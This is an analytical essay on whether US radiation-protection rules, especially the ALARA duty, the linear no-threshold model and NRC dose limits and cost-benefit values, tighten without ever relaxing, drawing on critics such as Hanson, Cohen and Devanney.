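# Safety standards that tighten but rarely relax: radiation protection, other regimes, and evaluation requirements for advanced AI

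## What a safety ratchet is, and how radiation rules are built

A safety ratchet is a standard or practice that tightens when there is reason to tighten it but does not loosen when there is equally strong reason to loosen it. The name comes from the workshop tool, whose toothed wheel turns only one way. The leading example is radiation protection. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories in the United States must keep radiation doses under a legal maximum and reduce them further as far as is reasonable. People have long argued over whether the second duty can ever be relaxed, and a similar question now arises about the tests that governments and developers require of advanced AI models.

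The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in 2010 on his blog Overcoming Bias, while politicians were calling for stricter drilling rules after that year's oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. He observed that people readily tighten a rule after a disaster, but hardly anyone proposes weakening one after a long time without a disaster. Some accidents will happen under any rule, so a standard that changes only after accidents can only get stricter. Hanson concluded that anyone who accepts this pattern might as well tighten the rule at once to the level it will eventually reach. He added that someone who can't imagine a rule strict enough, or a period without disasters long enough, to justify weakening the rule probably wants to outlaw the activity.

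The definition of a ratchet compares responses to equally strong evidence, but a disaster is much stronger evidence than a quiet decade. Suppose a regulator gives even odds to two possibilities: serious accidents happen once in 100 years on average, or once in 1,000. Ten years without an accident should lower the probability of the more dangerous possibility only from 50% to about 48%. A decade with an accident should raise it to about 91%, and it would then take roughly 250 quiet years to bring it back to 50%. A regulator who tightens a rule after an accident but doesn't relax it after a quiet decade may therefore simply be weighing the evidence correctly. The sign of a ratchet is that a rule doesn't relax even when there is good evidence that the hazard is smaller than assumed. For example, a rule would be a ratchet if it stayed the same after a study showed the hazard to be a tenth of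 what the rule assumed, but would have been tightened within a year if a study had shown the hazard to be ten times larger.

Hanson added the same evening that regulation does sometimes get weaker, and that he meant only the effect of having or not having a recent disaster. *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, a reply on the blog The Incidental Economist, disputed even this narrower claim. It argued that decades without a banking crisis helped bring about the repeal of Glass-Steagall, the US law that had separated commercial from investment banking. A physician quoted in the reply described dropping some monitoring rules as medical techniques became safer. These examples are recollections rather than measurements, but they show that a ratchet can be a matter of degree, with rules easier to tighten than to relax.

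Lee (2019) makes a stronger claim in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, a law-review article on American health care, arguing that regulation almost always produces more regulation. In his account, the costs of a rule fall on a large, scattered group who seldom notice them, while the people who gain from it organise to defend it. When the rule causes new trouble, the politically easy remedy is another rule. The theory concerns the quantity of regulation, which can grow while any particular standard stays the same, and Lee supports it with five episodes that he picked as illustrations. However, it does offer a mechanism that doesn't depend on disasters.

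### Standards that only look like ratchets

A standard can be strict without being a ratchet. US rules cap the dose to a worker's skin, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule of July 2026, explains the reasoning behind such caps. Researchers identify a dose below which the injury does not occur, and the regulator sets the limit below that dose, with a margin. The limit is strict because nobody who stays within it should suffer the injury. But if better research moved the threshold up or down, the same reasoning would lead the regulator to move the limit with it.

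Other standards hardly change in either direction. The limit for US radiation workers has stayed at 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of dose, explained below) despite pressure both to lower it and to raise it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose advice most of the field follows, cut its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to adopt the lower limit in 1991. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a lower limit, and in 2016 they abandoned a wider revision of the rules. Three petitions in 2015 asked for changes that included raising the limit to 10 rem, and the NRC denied them in 2021.

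The case for a lower limit was stronger than the petitioners' case, because the ICRP supported the lower limit, while the petitioners relied largely on hormesis, the claim that small doses of radiation are good for people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no authoritative scientific body willing to support hormesis as a basis for regulation. If the 5 rem limit reflects any bias, it is a bias against tightening. This fits a pattern in US environmental law. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation*, a law-review article, tries to explain why new findings are slow to produce stricter standards when they threaten to impose requirements on powerful interests.

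A requirement can also tighten because the hazard has grown, which might well look like a ratchet to someone who doesn't see it relax afterwards. Zhang, in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), describes two such requirements in the existing US rules. Licensees must give radiation training to workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and they must monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. A plant that takes on more hazardous repair work must therefore do more, but these requirements no longer apply once the work ends and expected doses fall back below the thresholds.

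### Doses, and two kinds of harm

The rem and the sievert both measure radiation dose weighted for its biological effect. One sievert is 100 rem, and one rem is 10 millisieverts. Most doses in ordinary life are measured in thousandths of these units, and 1 millisievert equals 100 millirem. Regulations usually refer to the *effective dose*, which accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. This lets a safety officer add an external dose from a gamma source to an internal dose from inhaled dust. A group's collective dose is the sum of its members' doses, measured in person-rem, so ten people who receive 0.1 rem each have a collective dose of 1 person-rem.

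Radiation harms people in two ways, and the rules treat them differently. *Tissue effects*, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them. Cancer and inherited genetic damage are *stochastic* effects, meaning they occur by chance. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe.

An effect's classification can change. Regulators have long treated cataracts as a tissue effect, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges growing evidence that they occur at lower doses than specialists once thought, and some research suggests that they may be stochastic. A US advisory council has recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5. The NRC regards the findings as preliminary and has kept the 15 rem limit.

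### Risk in proportion to dose

For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT). It assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose at which the added risk is zero:

*added risk = coefficient × dose*

According to Britain's former Health Protection Agency (HPA), the ICRP assumed in its 2007 recommendations a risk coefficient of about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer at low doses. The ICRP derived this figure from estimates of risk at higher doses, which it adjusted for the lower doses and dose rates that people usually receive. At that rate, a dose of 1 millisievert (0.001 sieverts) adds a fatal cancer risk of about 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

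*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) gives some everyday doses alongside the legal limits. The last column of the table applies the 5% coefficient to each.

| Dose | Millirem | Millisieverts | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight across the United States | 3.5 | 0.035 | about 0.2 in 100,000 |
| US limit for a member of the public, one year | 100 | 1 | 5 in 100,000 |
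| Average US dose from all sources, one year | 620 | 6.2 | 31 in 100,000 |
| US limit for a radiation worker, one year | 5,000 | 50 | 250 in 100,000 |

These are risks from a single flight or a single year. Pappas also reports an NRC calculation that 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The formula gives the same increase for seventy years at the public limit, because 70 millisieverts multiplied by 5% per sievert is 0.35%.

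Because the model is a straight line, the expected number of deaths depends only on the total dose, however it is spread over a population. One millisievert to each of 100,000 people and 10 millisieverts to each of 10,000 people both total 10,000 person-rem. Each results in five expected deaths, or one for every 2,000 person-rem. A regulator can therefore put a price on a person-rem and compare it with the cost of a shield or a filter.

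The straight line also means that cutting a worker's dose from 2 millisieverts to 1 removes as much risk as cutting it from 50 to 49. Under a threshold model, reductions below the threshold would have no benefit, so a regulator could stop there. Under LNT, every reduction has some benefit, so the only reason to stop is that further reductions would cost too much.

Scientists dispute whether the line holds at these doses. About 20,000 of every 100,000 Americans will die of cancer anyway, so counting deaths could not reveal five more. When the NRC adopted the LNT model for its 1991 rules, it acknowledged that science had not firmly established effects at very low doses. It chose the model as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence for a threshold.

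### A limit, and a duty below it

US rules protect people from stochastic effects in two layers. The first is the dose limit: 5 rem a year for workers, and 0.1 rem a year above natural background radiation for members of the public. An inspector compares a reading with the limit to decide pass or fail, and the cost of achieving a lower reading doesn't affect the result.

The LNT model assumes that every dose carries some risk, so the limit cannot separate safe doses from unsafe ones. A worker who received 5 rem every year for forty years would accumulate 2 sieverts, which at the international coefficient means a 10% added risk of fatal cancer. In its 1991 rules, the NRC justified the worker limit by aiming for a risk of death roughly equal to that in industries without radiation. That comparison is hard to defend for anyone who spends a whole career at the limit. It depends on most workers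 staying well below the limit, which is the purpose of the second layer.

This second layer is the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. It covers an employer's conduct as well as the measured doses. Suppose a technician receives 0.3 rem in a year, under the limit of 5 rem. If a cheap shield would have cut the dose to 0.2 rem and the employer never considered it, the employer may have failed in this duty despite meeting the limit. But a licensee need not reach the absolute minimum or try every possible method. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the 2015 petitions, it explained that compliance depends on whether a licensee has taken reasonable measures to track and, where necessary, reduce exposures.

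Only the word "reasonable" limits how far that formula requires doses to be reduced, and it has no number attached. Regulators have sometimes supplied one. In 1975 the NRC issued design objectives for releases from nuclear power plants. The Health Physics Society, the professional body for radiation-safety specialists, notes that NRC staff weighed costs and benefits before choosing the figures. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem a year to a member of the public, against a limit of 100. Such a figure gives engineers a specific target, which the general duty does not. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the general duty while keeping the dose limits.

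### From "practicable" to "reasonably achievable"

The wording of the duty has softened over the decades. According to Yeung (2019), in *The “As Low As Reasonably Achievable” (ALARA) principle*, in 1950 the ICRP urged "every effort" to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". During the 1950s it moved to the lowest *practicable* level, and its Publication 1 of 1959 has the phrase "as low as practicable". In 1966 this became "as low as is readily achievable". Yeung dates "as low as reasonably achievable" to the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, where it was followed by a qualifying phrase about social and economic considerations.

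American wording changed in a similar way, usually some years after the ICRP's, though it reached "reasonably achievable" slightly earlier. A 1954 federal handbook recommended "the lowest possible level in all cases". By 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was proposing rules to keep exposures and releases "as low as practicable". The Health Physics Society reports that between 1975 and 1976 the general duty in the US regulations changed from keeping doses as far below the limits "as practicable" to making "every reasonable effort" to keep them as low as reasonably achievable. The regulation also directed licensees to consider the state of technology and the economics of further improvement.

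Specialists now usually call the process *optimisation*. Under the ICRP's 2007 version, as quoted by the European ALARA Network (2021), the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose should all be kept "as low as reasonably achievable taking into account economic and societal factors". Britain has a related test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" from workplace hazards, including radiation.

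Each revision of the wording allowed more consideration of cost, and none required more protection. If the duty has tightened over the same period, the cause must be how regulators and operators apply it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Health Physics Society disagree about why the duty exists. The Commission calls ALARA an outgrowth of LNT, because if no dose is safe, less is always better. The Society reads the early documents as showing that the duty began as a precaution, since the limits might prove too high. The 1954 handbook did say that radiation has no threshold for causing gene mutations, but the reason it gave for keeping exposures low was that its own limits rested on the information then available and "cannot be regarded as permanent". A regulator who gave up LNT would therefore still have to address this second justification.

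## How a duty to reduce doses keeps tightening

The ALARA duty can require less as well as more because, under the US definition, licensees must weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. If a shield becomes more expensive, or radiation turns out to be less dangerous than researchers thought, that comparison should lead the licensee to do less.

### A cost test that works in both directions

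To decide whether a shield is worth buying, a licensee needs a price for the dose it prevents. The NRC supplied one in 2022, in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*. Its figure is $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, and it comes from multiplying two numbers:

*value of a person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of fatal cancer per person-rem*

The NRC valued a statistical life at $9.0 million and used the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk figure of 0.00058 per person-rem. Multiplying the two gives $5,220 per person-rem, which the NRC rounded to $5,200. The risk figure is slightly higher than the international coefficient of 5% per sievert, which equals 0.0005 per rem.

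The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a nuclear plant is considering three measures, with costs and doses invented for illustration. The last two columns compare each measure with the NRC's value and with half that value.

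| Measure | Cost | Dose averted (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem | At $5,200 | At $2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | 200 | $1,000 | Pass | Pass |
| B | $600,000 | 150 | $4,000 | Pass | Fail |
| C | $1,000,000 | 50 | $20,000 | Fail | Fail |

At $5,200 per person-rem, the plant should install A and B but not C. If new research halved the risk coefficient, the value would fall to $2,600 and B would fail the test too. B would also fail if the value stayed at $5,200 but its cost rose above $780,000. A higher risk coefficient would tighten the test, but C is so expensive that the coefficient would have to be almost four times higher before C passed.

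The NRC's dollar value per person-rem has risen at every revision. In 1975 the agency adopted $1,000 as an interim value for a rule on routine releases from power plants. The published studies in its record gave values from $10 to $980. It raised the value to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 in 2022. The latest increase came entirely from the value of a statistical life, which tripled from $3 million to $9 million, so the repeated increases may not be a ratchet. The risk coefficient fell from 0.00073 to 0.00058, partly because the older coefficient also counted non-fatal cancers and inherited effects. If only the coefficient had changed, the value per person-rem would have fallen by about a fifth.

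Inflation has loosened the original 1975 rule. In 2022, plants designing systems for radioactive waste still had to value each averted person-rem at $1,000, because the NRC had never updated that figure. As equipment prices rise and this value stays fixed, fewer measures pass the rule's cost-benefit test.

### Why practice moves mostly one way

The duty is symmetrical only if people actually apply the cost test, and several pressures push them towards a stricter one.

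One pressure comes from using past doses as targets. Every year the NRC publishes the doses at each plant. The latest volume, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (2026), ranks reactors by their three-year average dose. NRC staff use the data to compare plants and plan inspections, so managers have good reason to avoid a rise in doses.

But doses vary widely from year to year for ordinary reasons. At Monticello, a single-reactor plant in Minnesota, the collective dose was about 45 person-rem in 2022, 154 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. The reactor was out of service for longer in 2023 than in 2022 or 2024, and maintenance during shutdowns exposes workers to more radiation.

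Suppose a plant's annual dose varies by chance between 50 and 70 person-rem, and its managers set each year's target at the lowest dose so far. The target will fall towards 50, although neither the plant nor the risk has changed. The plant will then miss the target in most years unless it buys new protection. The new protection lowers the whole range, and eventually another record low makes the target stricter. A target based on an average would not keep tightening this way, because an average rises after a bad year. The NRC compares each year with a five-year average, so this kind of tightening depends on how managers set their own targets.

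A stronger pressure arises when people treat every available measure as required. In its July 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that the question of whether a reduction was reasonable had gradually turned into an expectation that licensees would use any available means of reducing dose, however small the reduction. In a statement that Zhang quotes, the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, similarly argues that ALARA often results in "dose minimization" when it should balance costs against benefits.

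Under that expectation, the plant in the example has to install A, B and C. Halving the risk coefficient makes no difference, because the coefficient no longer affects the decision. Each new robot or shield adds to the list of available measures and nothing removes the old ones, so the duty is a full ratchet that can tighten but not relax.

Some official guidance also favors further reductions. The NRC advises laboratories and other users of radioactive materials to make modifications that reduce releases unless an analysis shows that the cost is unreasonable or that the collective dose would not fall substantially. A licensee therefore has to produce an analysis only if it wants to leave a measure out, and for a cheap measure the analysis may cost more than the equipment.

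Inspections add to the pressure because a manager decides what is reasonable before a job begins, but an inspector may judge the decision afterwards, when the dose is known. No inspector will penalise the plant for buying a shield it didn't need. Suppose a shield costs $30,000 and would avert 2 person-rem. That is $15,000 per person-rem, nearly three times the NRC's value, so the manager should not buy it. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an inspector will disagree, and the dispute would cost the plant $400,000 in staff time and extra inspections. Leaving out the shield then has an expected cost of $40,000, which is $10,000 more than buying it.

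The NPR story *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) includes two complaints about this uncertainty. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to requiring people to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable" on a road that already has a 55 mph limit. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the principle a fair idea but said that in practice it forced companies to take increasingly stringent measures. She also found it ambiguous because people disagree about what is reasonable.

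Nieh's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most US states already require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit, and drivers cope, partly because they don't have to show that they could not have gone slower. A duty tightens when it is vague and the person who must comply expects a penalty for doing too little but none for doing too much.

Regulators may face a similar imbalance. If an agency lets a plant drop a precaution and a worker is later overexposed, the public can identify the decision and the victim. If the agency's demands delay a plant by a year, electricity customers bear the cost and will probably never know about it. A cautious official will therefore ask for more precautions. Lee similarly argues that the people who pay for a rule seldom notice the cost.

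Nobody can trace an individual cancer to a dose of 0.2 rem, so any blame in radiation protection will usually be for a reported dose rather than an illness. That gives officials a reason to care about small doses even when the expected harm is tiny. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how officials behave. Regulators also sometimes face blame for delay. In a May 2025 order, President Trump complained that the rules produced "irrational results" and told the NRC to reconsider ALARA. Fourteen months later, the agency proposed dropping the duty.

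### Good reasons to keep a low dose

It can be reasonable to keep doses low after the evidence of risk weakens, because equipment already in place is often worth keeping even when it would no longer be worth buying.

Suppose measure B costs $450,000 to install and $10,000 a year to run, and averts 10 person-rem a year for 15 years. The total is $600,000 for 150 person-rem, or $4,000 per person-rem. Once B is installed, the plant cannot recover the $450,000, and running B costs only $1,000 per person-rem averted. If the value placed on averting a person-rem then falls to $2,600, the plant should keep running B, even though B would no longer be worth installing. Switching it off would make sense only if the value fell below $1,000.

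The dose didn't rise when the risk estimate halved, but this isn't a ratchet, because a plant that follows the cost test will not replace B when it wears out, and a new plant will not install it. If plants still buy it at $4,000 per person-rem when the value is $2,600, they are ignoring the new evidence.

Plants may also have commercial reasons to spend more per person-rem than the NRC's value. A worker who reaches the annual dose limit cannot do more radiation work that year, so the plant must find someone else. The NRC noted in 2022 that operators, particularly of power reactors, voluntarily put a higher price on a person-rem because of labour shortages and labour costs. A plant that spends $10,000 to avert a person-rem may save part of that sum in wages.

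That explanation is less persuasive when doses are very low. Workers with a measurable dose in 2024 averaged 0.16 rem, so no more than about 3% of them could have reached 5 rem. Some specialists accumulate larger doses by moving from plant to plant, but labour costs probably can't justify a high price for every person-rem a plant averts.

### The NRC's diagnosis

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 2026 that the main problem was how people applied the standards, not the standards themselves. Some rules could seem to require continual reductions, even at very low doses, and licensees and regulators had often applied them "without a reasonable stopping point". The Commission said that a lack of clarity about when a licensee had done enough, along with the threat of enforcement, had encouraged dose reduction by rote.

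Its most concrete evidence concerns spending. Licensees' benchmarks for how much to pay to avert a person-rem vary widely, but the Commission reported that they generally exceed its official value for the health benefit, $5,200, by a significant margin. This fits the account of a duty that now demands more than its cost test would justify, but in 2022 the NRC had described such spending as a voluntary practice with commercial reasons behind it. The benchmarks do not show how much of the excess comes from fear of inspectors and how much from the cost of labour, though the wide variation between plants suggests that a single regulatory demand cannot explain all of it.

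The Commission also said that one scientific correction has neither changed the recommended limits in practice nor curbed efforts to minimise very low doses. Specialists lower their risk estimates when they apply them from high doses to lower ones, because the same dose seems to do less harm when the body receives it in small amounts. A lower risk estimate should reduce the effort that counts as reasonable, so this case comes close to a direct test for a ratchet, and there appears to be one. But the evidence is the Commission's own account of its experience, without a comparison of what plants spent before and after the correction.

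There are reasons to be cautious about the whole diagnosis. The Commission made it under a presidential order that had already criticised ALARA. Five years earlier, when it rejected the three petitions against its radiation rules, the Commission responded to some public comments that ALARA imposed excessive costs and held back the industry. It said the duty required only reasonable measures. It still says this, but now accepts that people have had trouble applying the duty. The Commission also estimates that its whole package of changes would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, which is a modest sum if the duty has been causing large-scale waste, although the estimate leaves out some effects.

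### The worker limit stayed the same while doses fell

The NRC declined to lower the dose limit for workers in 1991, citing its own regulatory experience, and again in 2012. If US radiation protection keeps tightening, the tightening comes from something other than that limit.

The NRC invited comments on a wider revision of its radiation rules in 2014 and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the changes, largely because they doubted the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the revision in December 2016 after concluding that the existing rules gave adequate protection. An agency that feared only blame for harm would have found it easier to accept the lower limit, especially since international specialists recommended it.

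The NRC included the ICRP's newer recommendations on the limit for the public in its 1991 rules, even as it declined the recommendation for workers. One change in line with expert advice is too little to show a ratchet, but it shows that the agency didn't resist every tightening.

Differences in procedure may explain why practice tightened more easily than the worker limit. The NRC must publish a proposal, analyse its costs and benefits, and answer critics before it can change the limit. To impose most new requirements on a plant it has already licensed, it must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. This *backfit test* covers new staff interpretations of old rules as well as new rules. But when expectations shift a little with each inspection and each year's target, a plant may have no single decision to challenge under this test.

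Doses have fallen a long way. The table gives figures from the NRC's annual reports. The average dose covers workers with a measurable reading at all types of licensee that must report, including power plants, fuel factories and industrial radiographers. The NRC adjusts the average to count people who worked at several sites only once.

| Annual report | Average measurable dose (rem) | Collective dose per power reactor (person-rem) |
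|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1995 | 0.32 | 199 |
| NRC, 2006 | 0.20 | 106 |
| NRC, 2008 | 0.18 | 88 |
| NRC, 2013 | 0.15 | 68 |
| NRC, 2024 | 0.16 | 53 |

The average worker's dose halved between 1995 and 2024, and the collective dose per reactor fell by almost three-quarters, while the limit stayed at 5 rem. Records from individual plants go back further. At Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, 1,636 workers received a total of 1,393 person-rem in 1978. In 2024, 1,196 workers received about 59 person-rem, although the plant generated more electricity than in 1978.

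However, the decline has slowed and in some places stopped. The average worker's dose was no lower in 2024 than in 2013. At Oconee, the annual collective dose averaged about 50 person-rem from 2015 to 2019 and about 51 from 2020 to 2024. Doses can also rise. NRC data show that in 2023 the average for boiling-water reactors, one of the two types in commercial use in the United States, was a statistically significant 12% above its five-year average, though the next year it was 10% below.

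A falling dose does not prove there is a ratchet. Between 1995 and 2024, plants may have adopted measures like A and B, which cost less than the harm they prevent. Those measures would have passed the cost test, and fewer measures should pass it as doses fall. At $5,200 per person-rem, eliminating the entire 1995 dose at an average reactor would have been worth about $1 million a year, compared with about $276,000 for the 2024 dose. Workers at all US power reactors together received 4,903 person-rem in 2024. Under the linear model, that implies about three eventual cancer deaths, and preventing them all would be worth about $25 million.

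Plants that followed the test would therefore reject more and more proposals, and their doses would level off. The recent figures fit that pattern, but they would also fit plants that had already installed every available measure. Only the cost of the latest measures can distinguish the two explanations. The industry's high spending benchmarks support the second, except to the extent that labour savings explain them.

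The proposed rule may provide a better test. Plants could keep their current practices, even where these go beyond what the NRC would require. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told NPR that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. The duty could end early in 2027, and if he is right, doses should then rise. If spending and doses stay the same, labour costs and the plants' own targets have probably done more than the regulation to keep doses down.

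## The case for letting standards loosen

Some critics of the radiation rules argue that a safety standard should loosen as readily as it tightens when the balance of benefits and costs changes. They reason that the money, labour and skill for safety are limited, so a rule that stays the same after its benefits shrink or its costs grow uses those resources where they do little good. If the rule also keeps a useful technology off the market, people suffer without it, and their suffering counts as much as the harm the rule prevents.

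The most exact version of the first premise comes from Jack Devanney, a naval architect whose company, ThorCon, has been developing a molten-salt reactor for Indonesia. In *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop* (2020), he argues that the last dollar spent on safety should in theory save the same amount of life expectancy in every method of generating electricity. If another $1 million would save one year of life at a nuclear plant and 50 years at a coal plant, spending it at the coal plant would save 49 more years. Devanney cites an estimate by the physicist Bernard Cohen that by the 1980s nuclear regulation had raised the cost of saving one more life to $2.5 billion. That is nearly 280 times the $9 million at which the NRC now values a statistical life, even before adjusting for inflation.

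The comparison assumes that money saved on radiation protection would be spent on saving lives elsewhere. A utility that saves $1 million on shielding will probably pass it to customers or shareholders, and none of it will buy filters for a coal plant. Cheaper electricity is a benefit, but a different one from saving lives.

### Cohen, and Bardach and Kagan

Cohen (1990), in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, compared US reactor rules, which tightened through the 1970s, to a ratchet wrench and argued that new information would normally change rules in both directions. He reported that the NRC kept requirements from the industry's early days even after experience showed they were stricter than necessary. Research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling systems worked better than expected and that radioactive iodine in water was less of a problem than assumed. The rules kept tightening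 anyway, which Cohen attributed to public concern and political pressure.

This is close to the definition of a ratchet, because the rules tightened even though the evidence favored loosening them. Cohen blamed the process for quadrupling the cost of a plant, but he accepted that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had taught real lessons, which added a few percent to costs. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* he also acknowledged that the NRC tried to balance safety against expense, although its staff privately conceded that their cost estimates were crude and usually too low. Most of the rules he discussed concern reactor accidents rather than the small doses of routine operation, which are the concern of ALARA.

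The general idea is older than Cohen's chapter. *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan's 1982 study of protective regulation, is about "regulatory unreasonableness" and includes a chapter on the regulatory ratchet, in its part on flexible enforcement and its limits. In its 2026 diagnosis of ALARA, the NRC likewise put most of the blame on how people applied the rules.

### Devanney's argument

Devanney's case against ALARA depends on what "reasonably achievable" means. Devanney, in *ALARA*, an essay that restates part of his book, argues that regulators take it to cover any requirement that leaves nuclear power competitive with other sources. If a plant can pay for a reduction in dose and still sell its electricity, the reduction is achievable, and a regulator who doesn't demand it is failing in his duty. The cost of the rules will then rise until it uses up whatever advantage nuclear power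 has. Since rules don't relax, it will also stay there when the advantage disappears:

*cost of rules = the larger of (previous cost of rules) and (rival's price − plant's cost without the rules)*

The table applies this formula to invented figures, in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Stage | Rival's price | Plant's cost without the rules | Cost of rules | Total cost of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
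| Start | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Engineers design a cheaper reactor | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Rival's price doubles | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Rival's price falls back | 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

In the second row, engineers cut costs by a cent, but complying with the rules uses up the saving, so nobody has a reason to invest in a better reactor. In the last row, nuclear power costs twice as much as its rival, and nobody builds it.

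These two problems have different causes. If the rules could loosen, their cost would drop to 3 cents in the last row and the plant would be competitive again. But the designers of the cheaper reactor would still gain nothing, because the rules would still tighten until its power cost as much as the rival's. Making ALARA reversible would therefore solve only one of Devanney's two problems, and he wants to abolish ALARA instead.

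Devanney believes something like this happened in the United States. Coal prices soared in the 1970s, and Bupp and Derian, two historians of the reactor industry, noticed that in 1976 coal at about four times its 1970 price still seemed only just competitive with nuclear power. Devanney thinks utilities were so desperate for new plants that they stopped resisting the regulator. Once one applicant had agreed to a practice that NRC staff recommended, it became the minimum for the next. By 2000 coal prices had fallen back to their 1970 level after inflation, but the nuclear rules stayed. When fracking later cut the price of gas, even nuclear plants that had long ago paid off their construction costs struggled to compete.

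This history has several problems. By Devanney's own account, fossil fuel prices cannot explain the most expensive American plants, whose owners were regulated monopolies that could pass almost any cost on to their customers. Several of his examples have little to do with radiation doses in normal operation, such as the rule that designers must assume a large pipe could break apart instantly, and the ban on sending several signals down one wire, which filled plants with cable. Costs began to climb around 1970, before the NRC adopted ALARA, and he says the principle largely codified what regulators were already doing. If so, deleting the phrase might not change much.

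The energy analyst Charles Komanoff offers a rival explanation to Devanney's. He found that the cost of US plants in the 1970s rose almost in line with the total nuclear capacity in operation or under construction, and he thought regulators were trying to keep the overall chance of a major accident constant as plants multiplied. Devanney objects that regulators should have considered the risk per unit of electricity, since twice as many plants also produce twice as much power. That is a good reason to think the policy was mistaken, but if Komanoff was right, the rules were responding to a growing hazard, and they would be a ratchet only if regulators refused to relax them when the number of plants fell.

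Devanney wants to replace ALARA with firm dose limits, each with a stated consequence for exceeding it. In his example scheme, a plant would have to shut down if radiation at its boundary measured 5 microsieverts an hour for more than a day. If a government changed the limits after a developer had signed a contract, the government would have to pay for the change or exempt existing plants. He wants one large relaxation followed by stability, because investors cannot plan around a standard that keeps changing.

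However, Devanney would set those limits by comparing nuclear power with coal or gas, and that comparison can change. He suggests that the rules could be about a hundred times looser where coal is the alternative but only ten times looser where gas is. A country that replaced its coal plants with gas would then have to tighten its nuclear limits tenfold. Anyone who wants standards to follow the balance of harms should accept this, but it would upset the investors he wants to reassure.

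### Crawford's and Chalmers's versions

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, brought the argument to a wider audience in a summary of Devanney's book (Crawford 2021). He attributes the different fates of coal and nuclear power to the reasons their costs rose. Coal's costs rose because miners won higher wages and companies reopened poor mines, and both changes could be reversed when prices fell. Nuclear costs rose because of regulation, and "once a regulation is in place, it's very difficult to undo", he writes.

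Crawford himself found the arguments compelling but wanted to hear the replies to them. He also asked for a clearer account of how much of the price of nuclear electricity comes from construction, finance and operation. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much looser rules would lower the price.

Alex Chalmers puts more weight on the science. In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, a 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress, he argues that regulators built ALARA on the linear no-threshold model and kept it after biologists learned how cells repair damaged DNA. His main example is a reactor that GE Hitachi proposed for Wales in 2013. During a four-and-a-half-year review, the British regulator required filters on every ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine buildings and a new duct layout. According to the company, the changes would reduce radiation exposure in normal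 operation by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating a banana.

At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, a reduction of that size is worth about 5 cents a year to each person who receives it. For 100,000 people, the total would be $5,200 a year, too little to pay for many filters. But the regulator also wanted the changes to improve ventilation in an accident. Chalmers replies that the design already had a separate safety system for accidents. Whether the filters were wasteful depends on how much they added to that system, which the banana comparison does not measure.

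Chalmers also tries to explain why new evidence has so little effect. Uncertainty about small doses should count against the linear model as much as for it, but scientists who believe in a threshold have to prove that doses below it have no effect, while the model's defenders need only appeal to caution. Established companies have little reason to join the debate, because clear and strict limits help them in court when a worker falls ill. In Britain, the power company EDF limits its workers' doses to 10 millisieverts a year, half the legal limit.

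### Whether "reasonable" means affordable

The obvious objection to Devanney is that the US definition weighs the cost of an improvement against its benefit, not against what a plant can afford. At the NRC's 1975 value of $1,000 per person-rem, a plant did not have to spend $20,000 on an improvement that averted less than 20 person-rem, even if it could easily afford to. Chalmers makes the same mistake when he writes that, from 1975, applicants had to show that any further equipment would make the plant unprofitable.

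Devanney's defence is that practice matters more than the definition. In a later essay, Devanney claims that applicants are not allowed to argue that a measure costs more than it is worth. That is too strong, given Cohen's evidence that the NRC did try to balance costs against benefits. But the NRC's own diagnosis supports a weaker claim, that people stopped paying attention to cost. The diagnosis doesn't show that the rules cancel out every saving until nuclear power is as expensive as its rivals.

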